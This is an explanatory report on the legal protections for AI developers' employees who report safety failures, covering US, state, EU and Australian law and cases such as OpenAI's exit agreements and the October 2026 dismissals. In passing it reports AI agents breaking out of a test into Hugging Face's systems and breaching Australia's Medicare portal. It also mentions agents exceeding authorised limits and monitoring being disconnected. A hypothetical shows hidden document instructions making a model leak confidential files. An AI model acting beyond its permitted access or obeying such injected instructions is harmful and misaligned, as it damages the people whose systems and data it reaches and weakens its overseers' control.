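| Classified work | Eight companies with agreements for classified networks in May 2026 | Payments, and the number of cleared staff |

The groups also overlap, because the military uses versions of models that commercial staff trained. An engineer without a clearance could introduce a flaw in training that causes a failure only cleared staff see.

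These figures do not cover Australia, where the public record is thinner. In July 2024 the Australian government announced that Amazon Web Services would build a Top Secret cloud for its defence and intelligence agencies, at a cost of at least A$2 billion. The agreement is for computing infrastructure, and the announcement does not show which developers' models the agencies would run on it. Much of what an engineer learned on the project would be intelligence information, so the PID Act would not protect her if she gave that information to the press.

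## What the law lets an AI developer's employee report

Most leading AI developers are American, so their employees' rights depend mainly on United States law. The government could prosecute an employee for a disclosure, and her employer could separately dismiss her for it. American whistleblower statutes deal mostly with dismissal. Unlike Australia's PID Act, they rarely give immunity from secrecy offences, so she has to know before she speaks that her listener is legally entitled to the information.

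### What the Espionage Act punishes

The main secrecy offence for a contractor's employee is section 793 of the Espionage Act. It applies to "whoever" holds the information, so an engineer at an AI developer can be prosecuted just as an official can. She commits the offence if she wilfully gives material "relating to the national defense" to someone "not entitled to receive it", and each count carries up to ten years in prison. If she passes on information orally, prosecutors must also prove she had reason to believe it could harm the United States or help a foreign country. Courts have generally not required that proof for documents, so handing over a test log is legally riskier than describing it.

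Section 793 is older than the modern classification system, so it does not mention classified markings. Prosecutors use a classified marking as evidence that the information was sensitive and that the recipient had no right to it. A defendant can reply that the information was already public or had little to do with defence.

She cannot defend herself by arguing that the public needed to know. In 1988 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Samuel Morison, a naval analyst who leaked to the press, and rejected his argument that Congress meant the Espionage Act to apply only to spies. In later cases trial judges have generally kept evidence of good motives from the jury, though they can consider motive in sentencing. An American defendant is therefore, from the start, in roughly the same position as McBride after the ruling on his oath.

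Gathering evidence can also be a crime. Under section 1924 of the federal criminal code, a contractor who knowingly removes classified documents, intending to keep them in an unauthorised place, faces up to five years in prison, even if nobody else sees them.

### The duties that come with a clearance

An engineer signs a nondisclosure agreement called Standard Form 312 before she sees anything classified. She promises, normally for life, to check that any recipient has authority to receive the information. If she breaks the agreement, she can lose her clearance and her job and be prosecuted, and she must hand over any money she earns from the breach. Under its terms, the agreement does not override her rights to report to Congress or to an inspector general, the watchdog inside a federal agency.

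Staff with security clearances must report any approach from a journalist seeking classified information, even if they refuse to help. An engineer who tentatively approaches a reporter and then decides not to go further may already have broken a rule if she doesn't report the conversation.

For most people, losing a clearance is probably a more realistic threat than prison, because the government can withdraw a clearance much more easily than it can win a prosecution. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that such decisions belong largely to the executive branch. Contractors' staff can usually get written reasons and a hearing before an administrative judge. Federal law also forbids officials to revoke a clearance in retaliation for a lawful report, but the employee normally has to appeal within the executive branch,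 because courts seldom examine whether a revocation was justified.

Cleared staff can challenge a classification they think is wrong, an option that is underused. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, encourages such challenges and provides a formal procedure for them. It also forbids officials to classify information to hide a breach of the law or avoid embarrassment. An engineer could use the procedure to argue that the result of a failed test should be unclassified, but she would have to keep it secret until she won.

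### Reporting a problem on a defence contract

Section 4701 of title 10 of the US Code forbids the Defense Department's contractors to dismiss, demote or otherwise punish staff for certain reports. The employee must reasonably believe that she has evidence of gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, a breach of law related to the contract, or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. She can report to:

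- a member of Congress or a representative of a congressional committee;
- an inspector general;
- the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress;
- a department employee who oversees or manages the contract;
- the Justice Department or another law-enforcement agency;
- a court or grand jury;
- someone at the company whose job includes investigating misconduct.

The press is not on the list. Under the department's purchasing rules, section 4701 gives no right to disclose classified information beyond what other laws allow. An engineer with classified evidence can send it over a secure system to cleared staff in the inspector general's office, but she cannot email it to her senator.

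If the company punishes her, she has three years to complain to the inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The department can then order the company to reinstate her. If the department refuses, or has not decided after about seven months, she can sue the company in federal court.

How useful this is to an engineer depends partly on whether she trusts the inspector general. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Defense Department's inspector general along with more than a dozen others. The office still takes reports, but she could reasonably wonder whether it would pursue one that embarrassed the department's leaders.

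Section 4701 refers to contracts and grants, which may leave a gap that particularly affects AI developers. The Pentagon's 2025 deal with OpenAI was an "other transaction agreement", a flexible arrangement for prototypes that is exempt from most purchasing rules. A developer could argue that section 4701 does not protect staff working under such an agreement, and no court is known to have settled the question.

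If the company defrauded the government, the False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf, keep part of any money recovered, usually 15 to 30 per cent, and seek compensation for retaliation. The employee would have to show that what the company concealed was important to the government's decision to pay. The case begins under seal, but the seal does not permit her to put classified evidence in the complaint.

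### When the customer is an intelligence agency

Section 4701 does not protect a contractor's employee whose report relates to an intelligence agency's activities, or who discovered the problem while working for one. The National Security Agency (NSA) is part of the Defense Department, so an engineer could lose the protection by moving from another Pentagon project to one for the NSA.

Section 3234 of title 50 partly fills the gap. It forbids retaliation against intelligence contractors' staff for lawful reports of illegality, gross waste or danger to the public. They can report to the agency's head or inspector general, the Director of National Intelligence, or the congressional intelligence committees. But the section leaves enforcement to the President, who heads the branch of government that hired the company, and gives the employee no general right to sue her employer.

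A 1998 law sets out how intelligence staff, including contractors' employees, can take classified concerns to Congress.

1. The employee reports an "urgent concern", such as a serious problem or a flagrant breach of the law in an intelligence activity, to the inspector general.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible.
3. If it does, it goes to the head of the agency, who has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees.
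4. If the inspector general rejects the report or passes it on inaccurately, the employee can approach the committees herself. She must first tell the agency's head, through the inspector general, and follow instructions on how to make contact securely.

A concealed failure in a model that analysts rely on might well count as an urgent concern. A difference of opinion about policy does not, and a complaint that the test was too easy probably would not either.

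The route's best-known use was in 2019, when an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint urgent and credible, but the acting Director of National Intelligence did not forward it within seven days. The committees received it a few weeks later, after the inspector general told them it existed. Officials could not keep a delayed complaint from the committees indefinitely, at least when the inspector general was willing to pursue it.

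### The Senate's contractor bill

The U.S. Senate passed the *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (S. 4631) by unanimous consent on 21 May 2026. The bill would remove the intelligence exception from section 4701 and from section 4712 of title 41, which covers contractors to other federal agencies. An engineer on an NSA project could then use the remedies in section 4701, including a lawsuit, and would no longer depend on the President to enforce her rights.

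The bill would also protect someone who refuses an order to break a law related to the contract. It would bar officials from asking a company to punish a whistleblower. If the inspector general's investigation found that an official had done so, the head of the agency could propose discipline. No employment contract or arbitration agreement could remove these rights. The bill's definition of a "protected individual" includes contractors and subcontractors themselves, so an outside evaluation firm working as a subcontractor might be able to claim protection.

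S. 4631 would give more people a remedy for retaliation, but it does not mention classified information and would not allow anyone else to receive it lawfully. It also refers only to contracts and grants, so it would not resolve the doubt about other transaction agreements. There is no known record that the House has passed it.

### California, New York and commercial work

An employee on ordinary commercial work has to rely mainly on state law. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects her if she reports a suspected breach of the law internally or to a government agency. It applies even if reporting problems is part of her job, as it is for safety testers. Ganz and Koch point out that other states are less consistent about this. California law also presumes that a dismissal within 90 days of a protected report is retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise.

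Section 1102.5 does not cover dangers that break no law. California's SB 53, an AI safety statute in force since January 2026, covers some of these, but only for employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. They can report a breach of SB 53, which could include a false statement about catastrophic risk, or a specific and substantial danger arising from such a risk. They can report internally, to the state's Attorney General or to a federal authority. The threshold for "catastrophic" is very high. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives it as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An earlier draft of the law, analysed by LawAI, required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries.

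The harm must also come from the model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. LawAI gave the example of a model that could guide terrorists in using conventional explosives. A tester who reported that danger would probably have had no protection under the draft, even if the company had lied about the test results.

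SB 53's definition also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. The danger a model poses during a lawful military operation could therefore fall outside the definition, however many lives are at stake. A state law also cannot authorise anyone to reveal federal secrets, so an engineer with classified evidence could not safely give it to California's Attorney General.

New York law protects more reports of danger. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law and the danger threatens nowhere near 50 deaths. The employee must usually try to tell her employer before going to a public body. Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the exception among the states, but LawAI describes a similar rule in Illinois. Neither state's law protects most staff at a developer in San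 Francisco.

Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. In theory, an employer could be barred from firing an employee for reporting a danger that breaks no law, but still be able to sue her for revealing how the model works.

Federal agencies also pay for some tips. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, describes awards of 10 to 30 per cent when a tip to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) leads to penalties above $1 million. A tip that a developer misled investors about its safety tests could qualify. But the SEC awarded only $60 million in the 2025 financial year, a steep fall, and its current leadership had brought just one AI-related fraud case by March 2026. The Justice Department's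 scheme rewards only information the government does not already have. Debevoise warns that this gives employees a reason to go to prosecutors before telling their company.

### The federal AI bills

Sayidali and colleagues illustrate a gap in existing law with a 2026 accident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had seen the danger beforehand and told the government.

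The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792, 2025) would improve her position. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with five colleagues from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report a breach of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal an advanced AI system, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to managers, regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General or any member of Congress. An employee who won a retaliation case would get her job back and twice her lost pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights.

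*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold 2025) describes an invented case that shows how far S. 1792 goes beyond SB 53. Testers find that a new model can carry out cyberattacks that cripple infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds weak safeguards, releases the model and misrepresents the test results. Damage on that scale would not reach SB 53's billion-dollar threshold, though the false statements might separately break the law. Under S. 1792, the danger would be enough for an employee's report to be protected.

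S. 1792 does not mention classified information, but it protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure. An engineer who gave classified test results to an uncleared official would probably not be protected and could be prosecuted. People could misread the bill as allowing such a disclosure, because it expressly covers dangers to national security and lists "any Member of Congress" as a recipient. Adding a sentence that specifies which offices can receive classified information from cleared staff would make that mistake less likely.

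The bill went to a Senate committee in May 2025, and there is no known record of either chamber passing it. In June 2026 Grassley and a Democratic senator, Chris Coons, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment covers contractors as well as employees, which Sayidali and colleagues thought made it stronger, but the gain may be small because S. 1792 already covers independent contractors.

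Whether the amendment became law is unconfirmed. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the version passed by the House with one from a Senate committee. A later text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated 8 December and refers to a joint explanatory statement, the usual sign of a compromise between the two chambers. Its title on research and testing includes a pilot programme for protecting data in AI systems but nothing on whistleblowers. This is weak evidence that the amendment was dropped, because a rule about retaliation would fit better among the provisions on contracting or under "Other Matters". An employee cannot rely on the amendment unless it appears in the enacted law.

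The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June to gather comments before introducing a bill. Section 113 concerns retaliation against AI whistleblowers. The draft would require developers to manage catastrophic risk, which it defines with the same 50-person and billion-dollar thresholds as SB 53 and the same exclusion for lawful federal activity. A developer could therefore comply with those duties while ignoring a danger that arises only in lawful military use. The draft defines a "critical safety incident" more broadly, to include any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures.

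The draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call. If the override included SB 53's protection for employees, workers in California would depend much more on section 113.

Another Senate proposal could help whistleblowers indirectly. It would direct the Secretary of Defense to set reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). If those requirements covered failed safety tests, concealing one would break a rule, and an employee who reported it would have a much clearer claim under section 4701.

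| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Protects reports of danger when no law is broken? | Position on classified information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 4701, defence contractors | Law | Yes, if substantial and specific | No new right to disclose it; intelligence work excluded |
| Section 3234, intelligence contractors | Law | Yes, if substantial and specific | Lawful reports to listed officials and committees |
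| SB 53, California | Law | Yes, above the catastrophic threshold | Cannot authorise disclosure of federal secrets |
| Section 740, New York | Law | Yes, if substantial and specific | Cannot authorise disclosure of federal secrets |
| S. 4631, contractors | Passed by the Senate | Yes, if substantial and specific | Not mentioned; would remove the intelligence exception |
| S. 1792, AI whistleblowers | Bill in committee | Yes, if substantial and specific | Not mentioned; protects only "lawful" acts |

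### Europe's rules and their military exclusions

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects some disclosures to the press. It covers people who learn through their work of breaches of EU law in listed areas. They can report internally or to a public authority, which must normally acknowledge the report within seven days and give feedback within three months. If nobody takes appropriate action in time, they can go public. They can go public without reporting first if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or have little chance of success.

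The directive also gives people who gather evidence more protection than the PID Act does, because it grants them immunity for how they obtained the information unless obtaining it was a crime in itself.

Since August 2026 the directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, before the legal protection began.

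Neither law gives much help to an employee who wants to report something involving military secrets. The directive leaves national rules on classified information in place and generally does not apply to reports about defence procurement. The AI Act excludes systems that customers use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the developer also sells the model to the public in Europe, the Act applies to the public version, and staff can report breaches involving that version.

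An engineer in California could send the AI Office an anonymous report, but European law would do little to stop her American employer from dismissing her if it found out. Sending classified material would be far more dangerous. Under Section 794 of the Espionage Act, giving defence information to a foreign government with intent or reason to believe that it will harm the United States or help a foreign nation can be punished by life imprisonment.

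### One failed test under three contracts

Suppose a safety tester in California works for a developer whose model is meant to handle confidential files. She finds that hidden instructions in a document can make the model send those files to an outsider. Her manager deletes the finding from the report to the customer, a defence organisation. Nobody has been hurt, and the failure is unlikely to kill 50 people or cause a billion dollars of damage.

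In the first version, the customer is a private aircraft manufacturer that has bought the ordinary commercial product for its offices. If the developer promised to share its test results, hiding one may be fraud, and section 1102.5 would protect the tester if she reported it to a compliance officer or a government agency. If the developer made no such promise, it may have broken no law, and the tester has little protection.

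Calling the manufacturer would be the simplest remedy, but she could lose her job and be sued for breach of confidence, because the manufacturer is neither her employer nor a public authority. S. 1792 would not protect her, since it does not list customers among the people an employee can tell.

In the second version the customer is the Defense Department, under an ordinary unclassified contract. Section 4701 protects the tester if she calls the official who oversees the contract, provided she reasonably believes that her manager has broken a law related to it or grossly mismanaged it. The same call could end her career if the work were commercial. She can also go to the inspector general or to Congress. Publishing what she knows is still risky, because unclassified technical data about military equipment can be subject to export controls, and releasing it to foreigners without permission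 can be a crime.

In the third version, the contract and the test logs are classified. Her grounds for reporting are the same, but she can report to fewer people. She can speak to a manager or contract official who has the right clearance and a need to know, or use the inspector general's secure system. She cannot take the logs home or show them to an uncleared lawyer. If the customer is the NSA, she must use the intelligence channels and cannot rely on section 4701 if her employer retaliates.

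The table assumes that she reasonably suspects the concealment broke the law.

| Whom she tells | Commercial contract | Unclassified defence contract | Classified defence contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company compliance staff | Protected by state law | Protected by state and federal law | Protected if they are cleared and need to know |
| The customer | Not protected | Protected if she tells an official overseeing the contract | Protected if that official is cleared for the project |
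| An inspector general | Usually has no role | Protected | Protected through a secure system |
| Congress | Uncertain; S. 1792 would protect it | Protected | Protected only through authorised secure channels |
| California's Attorney General | Protected | Probably protected | Likely crime if she reveals classified details |
| The EU's AI Office | Weak protection against a US employer, and only for breaches of EU law | Weak protection, and none if the system is exclusively military | Serious crime if she reveals classified details |
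| The press | Dismissal or a lawsuit | Dismissal or a lawsuit; possible prosecution over export-controlled data | Up to ten years in prison per count |

The tester's position is best on the unclassified defence contract. Classification doesn't take away her right to tell the customer, but telling the wrong person has far more serious consequences. It also limits what she can do if the official ignores her. On the commercial contract she could resign and risk a lawsuit, but on the classified one, once she has gone to the inspector general and the congressional committees, she can't lawfully reveal the details to anyone else.

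### Should the law protect going to the press?

Ganz and Koch write that international best practice protects public disclosure when danger is urgent or nobody deals with wrongdoing, but they do not recommend it for American AI laws because it is "unprecedented in the US". That is too broad as a description of American law in general, because federal employees already have protection when they report serious wrongdoing or danger to a journalist, unless the information is classified or a statute specifically forbids its release. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to take marshals off some flights. An agency regulation restricted the information, but the court held that a regulation could not remove his protection. Congress could give AI developers' staff a similar right without a new principle.

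The best argument for letting employees go to journalists is that it would put pressure on companies and agencies to act on internal reports. Under the present rules, a company or agency that receives an unwelcome report can wait, because the employee has nowhere else to take it. If she could lawfully call a journalist after three months of inaction, her managers would have a reason to deal with the problem before then.

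Opponents also have good reasons for caution. LawAI warns that publishing details of a dangerous capability could help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it. Bullock and Arnold worry that an overly broad law would let disgruntled staff give technical secrets to competitors. An employee on a secret project may well be wrong, and nobody can take back a news story. The tester in the example knows that the written report left out the failure, but someone may have told the customer about it in a classified briefing she did not attend.

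A conditional right to go public, like Europe's, seems reasonable for unclassified safety failures. The employee would first have to report to an authority, and could then tell the press what the danger was, but not how to reproduce it. Trade secrets would lose a little protection, but companies could still sue anyone who published more than the warning required.

The case is much weaker for classified information. An engineer who sees one part of a project cannot easily judge what an enemy could learn from a test result, and foreign intelligence services monitor the news. Some members of Congress have proposed letting defendants in Espionage Act cases argue that they acted in the public interest, but no such defence has become law. Even if one did, the government could try to keep evidence of wrongdoing from the jury, as the Australian government did in McBride's case. It would probably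 help more people to give cleared staff an independent office with AI expertise, a deadline for its response and a protected route to Congress if the office failed to act.

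## What happened when AI developers' employees raised concerns

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or disclose that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the part they had already earned. AIWI's case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* traces how the terms became public.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

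Daniel Kokotajlo worked on OpenAI's governance and safety teams for two years. He resigned in April 2024 because he thought the company was neglecting safety as it hurried to build more powerful models, and he refused to sign its exit agreement. On 11 May he wrote on LessWrong, an online forum, that the equity he had given up was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. News outlets estimated its value at $1.7 million to $2 million. He also wrote that he was still bound by confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined.

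Vox published an investigation of OpenAI's exit agreements on 17 May. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours, and the next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologised and said he had not known about the clause threatening to do so. Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on the clause. OpenAI removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit agreement and released former staff from it, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. Anthropic removed similar terms from its severance agreements that June.

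Kokotajlo could describe OpenAI's exit terms because he had not signed them, and he revealed nothing about how a model worked. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed the terms. Press coverage led OpenAI to change its policy within days. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the law offered Kokotajlo little protection at the time.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI developers to stop enforcing bans on criticism, set up anonymous reporting, support open criticism, and not retaliate against staff who share confidential information about risks. OpenAI replied that it welcomed debate and already had an anonymous hotline.

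Five of the 13 signatories still worked for one of the two companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name, and the other four, all at OpenAI, stayed anonymous. Six of the eight former employees signed openly.

| Named signatory | Position when the letter appeared | What AIWI reports since |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Formerly OpenAI | Runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
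| William Saunders | Formerly OpenAI | Testified to the US Senate in September 2024; now at Anthropic |
| Daniel Ziegler | Formerly OpenAI | Now at Anthropic |
| Jacob Hilton | Formerly OpenAI | Runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit |
| Carroll Wainwright | Formerly OpenAI | Technical job at an undisclosed organisation |
| Ramana Kumar | Formerly Google DeepMind | Leads an open-source software project |
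| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | Still there, leading a research team |

Signing evidently did not end the signatories' careers, and Anthropic hired two of them. But the group was unusually employable, and most had already left the company they were criticising. Nothing is publicly known about what happened to the four anonymous OpenAI employees.

In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements illegally prevented staff from warning regulators. Five senators wrote to Altman about the agreements that month. There is no known public record of any SEC action. AIWI credits the affair with influencing later bills on AI whistleblowers.

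Kokotajlo also told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of very advanced AI, and said the communications and lobbying teams increasingly influenced what was considered appropriate to publish. This is one former employee's impression, but it concerns research that staff were trying to publish openly, not leaks.

### Disputed dismissals before October 2026

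OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024 for an alleged leak. He said he had sent a document about safety and security to three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he considered sensitive. Thezvi's *OpenAI #8* discussed his account that June.

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive, whom Tech Brew (2026) named as Ryan Beiermeister. She had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica and, according to Sayidali and colleagues, had raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague and that the decision was unrelated to her objections. She called the accusation "absolutely false" (KFGO, *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*).

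No court is known to have examined either dismissal. Beiermeister lost her job within weeks of objecting, which is consistent with retaliation. But safety executives object to products as part of their work, so almost any dismissal of one would follow an objection. Sayidali and colleagues argue that retaliation is nearly impossible to prove, and that this itself sends a message to the employees who remain.

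### The October 2026 dismissals

The most closely reported case followed the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. OpenAI let two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was METR's technical point of contact, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

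On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed all three researchers. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), and alleged a pattern of misconduct. It did not say what the information was or which procedures it meant.

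A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* and gave further details on social media. They described three different reasons for dismissal.

| Employee | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies then in force |
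| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details and never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she clicked on a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

Balesni's outside contacts were about a proposed agreement between companies to keep their models monitorable. Developers catch misbehaviour partly by reading a model's written reasoning, which has become a less reliable guide in newer models. On 1 September The Information had published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that raised concerns about monitorability. The three denied being the source and said the leak had damaged their work. They had also heard rumours about a memo to the board, which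 they said OpenAI had never raised with them.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also released an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations to embed outside auditors, keep models monitorable and let staff talk openly with outside safety groups. The memo denied that OpenAI dismisses people for raising concerns.

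### What remains unproved

OpenAI's public statements leave the role of the METR contacts unclear. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that the company had not linked the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. But NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) paraphrased OpenAI as saying that the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was part of the complaint. METR presumably knows what Korbak sent it, but declined to comment. Its silence is weak evidence for either side because it depended on OpenAI's permission for any further access.

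Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak and colleagues concede that OpenAI was writing its policies "in real time" during the investigation, so Korbak could have acted in good faith and still broken a rule. Wang admits opening the email. But a real breach could still be a pretext if OpenAI had tolerated the same conduct by less outspoken employees. Testing that would require the rules in force at the time, the messages and a comparison with how OpenAI treated other employees, none of which is public.

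Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason for his dismissal orally, with no specifics and nothing in writing. If that is right, he could not answer the accusation, and his former colleagues could not learn which conduct to avoid. The company may have good reasons to keep personnel records private, including the risk of a lawsuit, but they do not explain why it would withhold the details from the people it dismissed.

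Critics emphasize the timing of the dismissals. Koch et al. (2026) point out in their commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that Altman had endorsed "employee-like access" for independent evaluators on 12 September. OpenAI's president then signed the White House accord, which included a commitment to outside auditing, and the dismissals came two days later. The sequence is embarrassing for OpenAI but does not establish a motive, because a company can want outside evaluators and still insist on deciding what they see.

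It is also uncertain whether whistleblower law would help the three. METR is a private nonprofit, so telling it something is not the same as reporting to a government agency. They would have a better claim to protection for any concerns they raised inside OpenAI, but they would have to show that those concerns led to the dismissals.

Korbak and colleagues wrote that the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They had contacts inside the company and so were in a position to know, but they were also defending their reputations, and no known survey has measured the effect. In July, before the dismissals, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition on slowing the development of the most advanced AI. A similar petition now would roughly test whether staff have become more cautious. On 31 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*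 that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at the company.

### People who resigned and spoke publicly

Other employees left and then gave general warnings. According to 10News, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote in a public letter that "the world is in peril". He also suggested that it was hard to make sure an organisation's principles guided its actions.

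Jacob Coxon attracted far more attention when he left Anthropic in September, after three years researching AI training there and at OpenAI. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that his letter drew more than 100 million views within days and helped unite three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. Lawmakers called for new rules, according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). The New York City Council invited him to testify, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

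Neither man is known to have faced legal action. Like the Google staff who opposed classified work, they were mainly criticising the direction of a company or an industry. An engineer who wants to warn that a particular safeguard fails has a harder task, because she has to give enough detail for people to believe her, and her confidentiality agreement covers those details.

Contracts can still silence former employees. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a critical book about the company, now called Meta. Meta then used an arbitration clause to obtain an order that stopped her from promoting the book. A British member of parliament said she faced a fine of $50,000 for each breach, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety. Her case did not involve an AI model, but it is probably a better guide than McBride's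 to what employees doing ordinary commercial work at an AI developer risk by speaking out.

### What AIWI's case collection can show

AIWI publishes case studies of AI whistleblowers on its website. It labels the one on the Right to Warn letter by company, country, year, issue and the channels people used. The only overall figure AIWI is known to have published comes from its earlier review of six named whistleblowers, all of whom had tried internal channels first. It is not known to have published how it selects cases, or what share of all its cases began internally, stayed anonymous or involved retaliation.

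Those shares cannot be estimated from the six, because a review of named whistleblowers leaves out everyone who stayed anonymous, and six people would be too few for a reliable percentage. Counting the website's labels would also be misleading. AIWI lists the channels for the Right to Warn case as public and regulatory, so a simple count would treat it as a case with no internal report, although some of the 13 may well have complained internally first. The count would also treat the 13 as one case, despite their very different experiences.

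A larger collection would still not show what share of the employees who saw serious safety failures stayed silent. Suppose 12 employees were known to have reported such failures. The list would be the same whether 24 people had seen them, in which case half stayed silent, or 1,200 had, in which case 99 per cent did.

Known cases also exaggerate how often reporting ends badly, because they usually become public through conflict. If an engineer reports a fault and her manager fixes it within the week, the case is unlikely to be written up. A similar reason probably explains why the Australian interviews with whistleblowers gave a darker picture than the workforce survey.

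The absence of known cases is equally hard to interpret. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no public record of whistleblowing, retaliation or leaks at two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Their staff may have had nothing to report, or they may have had concerns but been too frightened to raise them.

OpenAI's exit agreements are a rare case in which the number of people who stayed silent later became roughly known. If the estimate of 500 signatories is right, hundreds of people kept quiet about the terms, some perhaps since 2017, until one person refused to sign. They were silent about a contract that punished them for speaking, so the figure can't be applied to safety failures. But the case shows that hundreds of AI employees can know something of public interest for years without it reaching the press.

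### The breach of the Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

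No known evidence shows whether any employee tried to report the breach, inside or outside OpenAI. The three-month gap has several possible explanations.

- Nobody at OpenAI noticed in June, and staff found the breach later. NPR reported that the company had been reviewing its agents' past activities and notifying the organisations affected.
- An employee noticed and reported it internally, and the company took weeks to investigate or to decide whom to tell.
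- An employee noticed and said nothing.

The first is quite plausible, because the agents were working without close supervision. Members of Congress have also asked OpenAI about reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during some earlier tests. If those reports are accurate, staff had less chance of seeing a breach as it happened.

OpenAI's record on other incidents makes the second explanation plausible too. Koch wrote that the company kept at least one incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Altman said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." However, a hotline fixes only silence by staff, not delay by the company.

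A letter published by Representative Casar's office asked whether anyone inside or outside OpenAI had warned the company before the Hugging Face incident. A follow-up from the same office complained that OpenAI had acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" without describing or counting them. It also asked how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had exceeded its authorised limits, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reported that the company had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June. Those disclosures are not known to include any internal warnings from staff.

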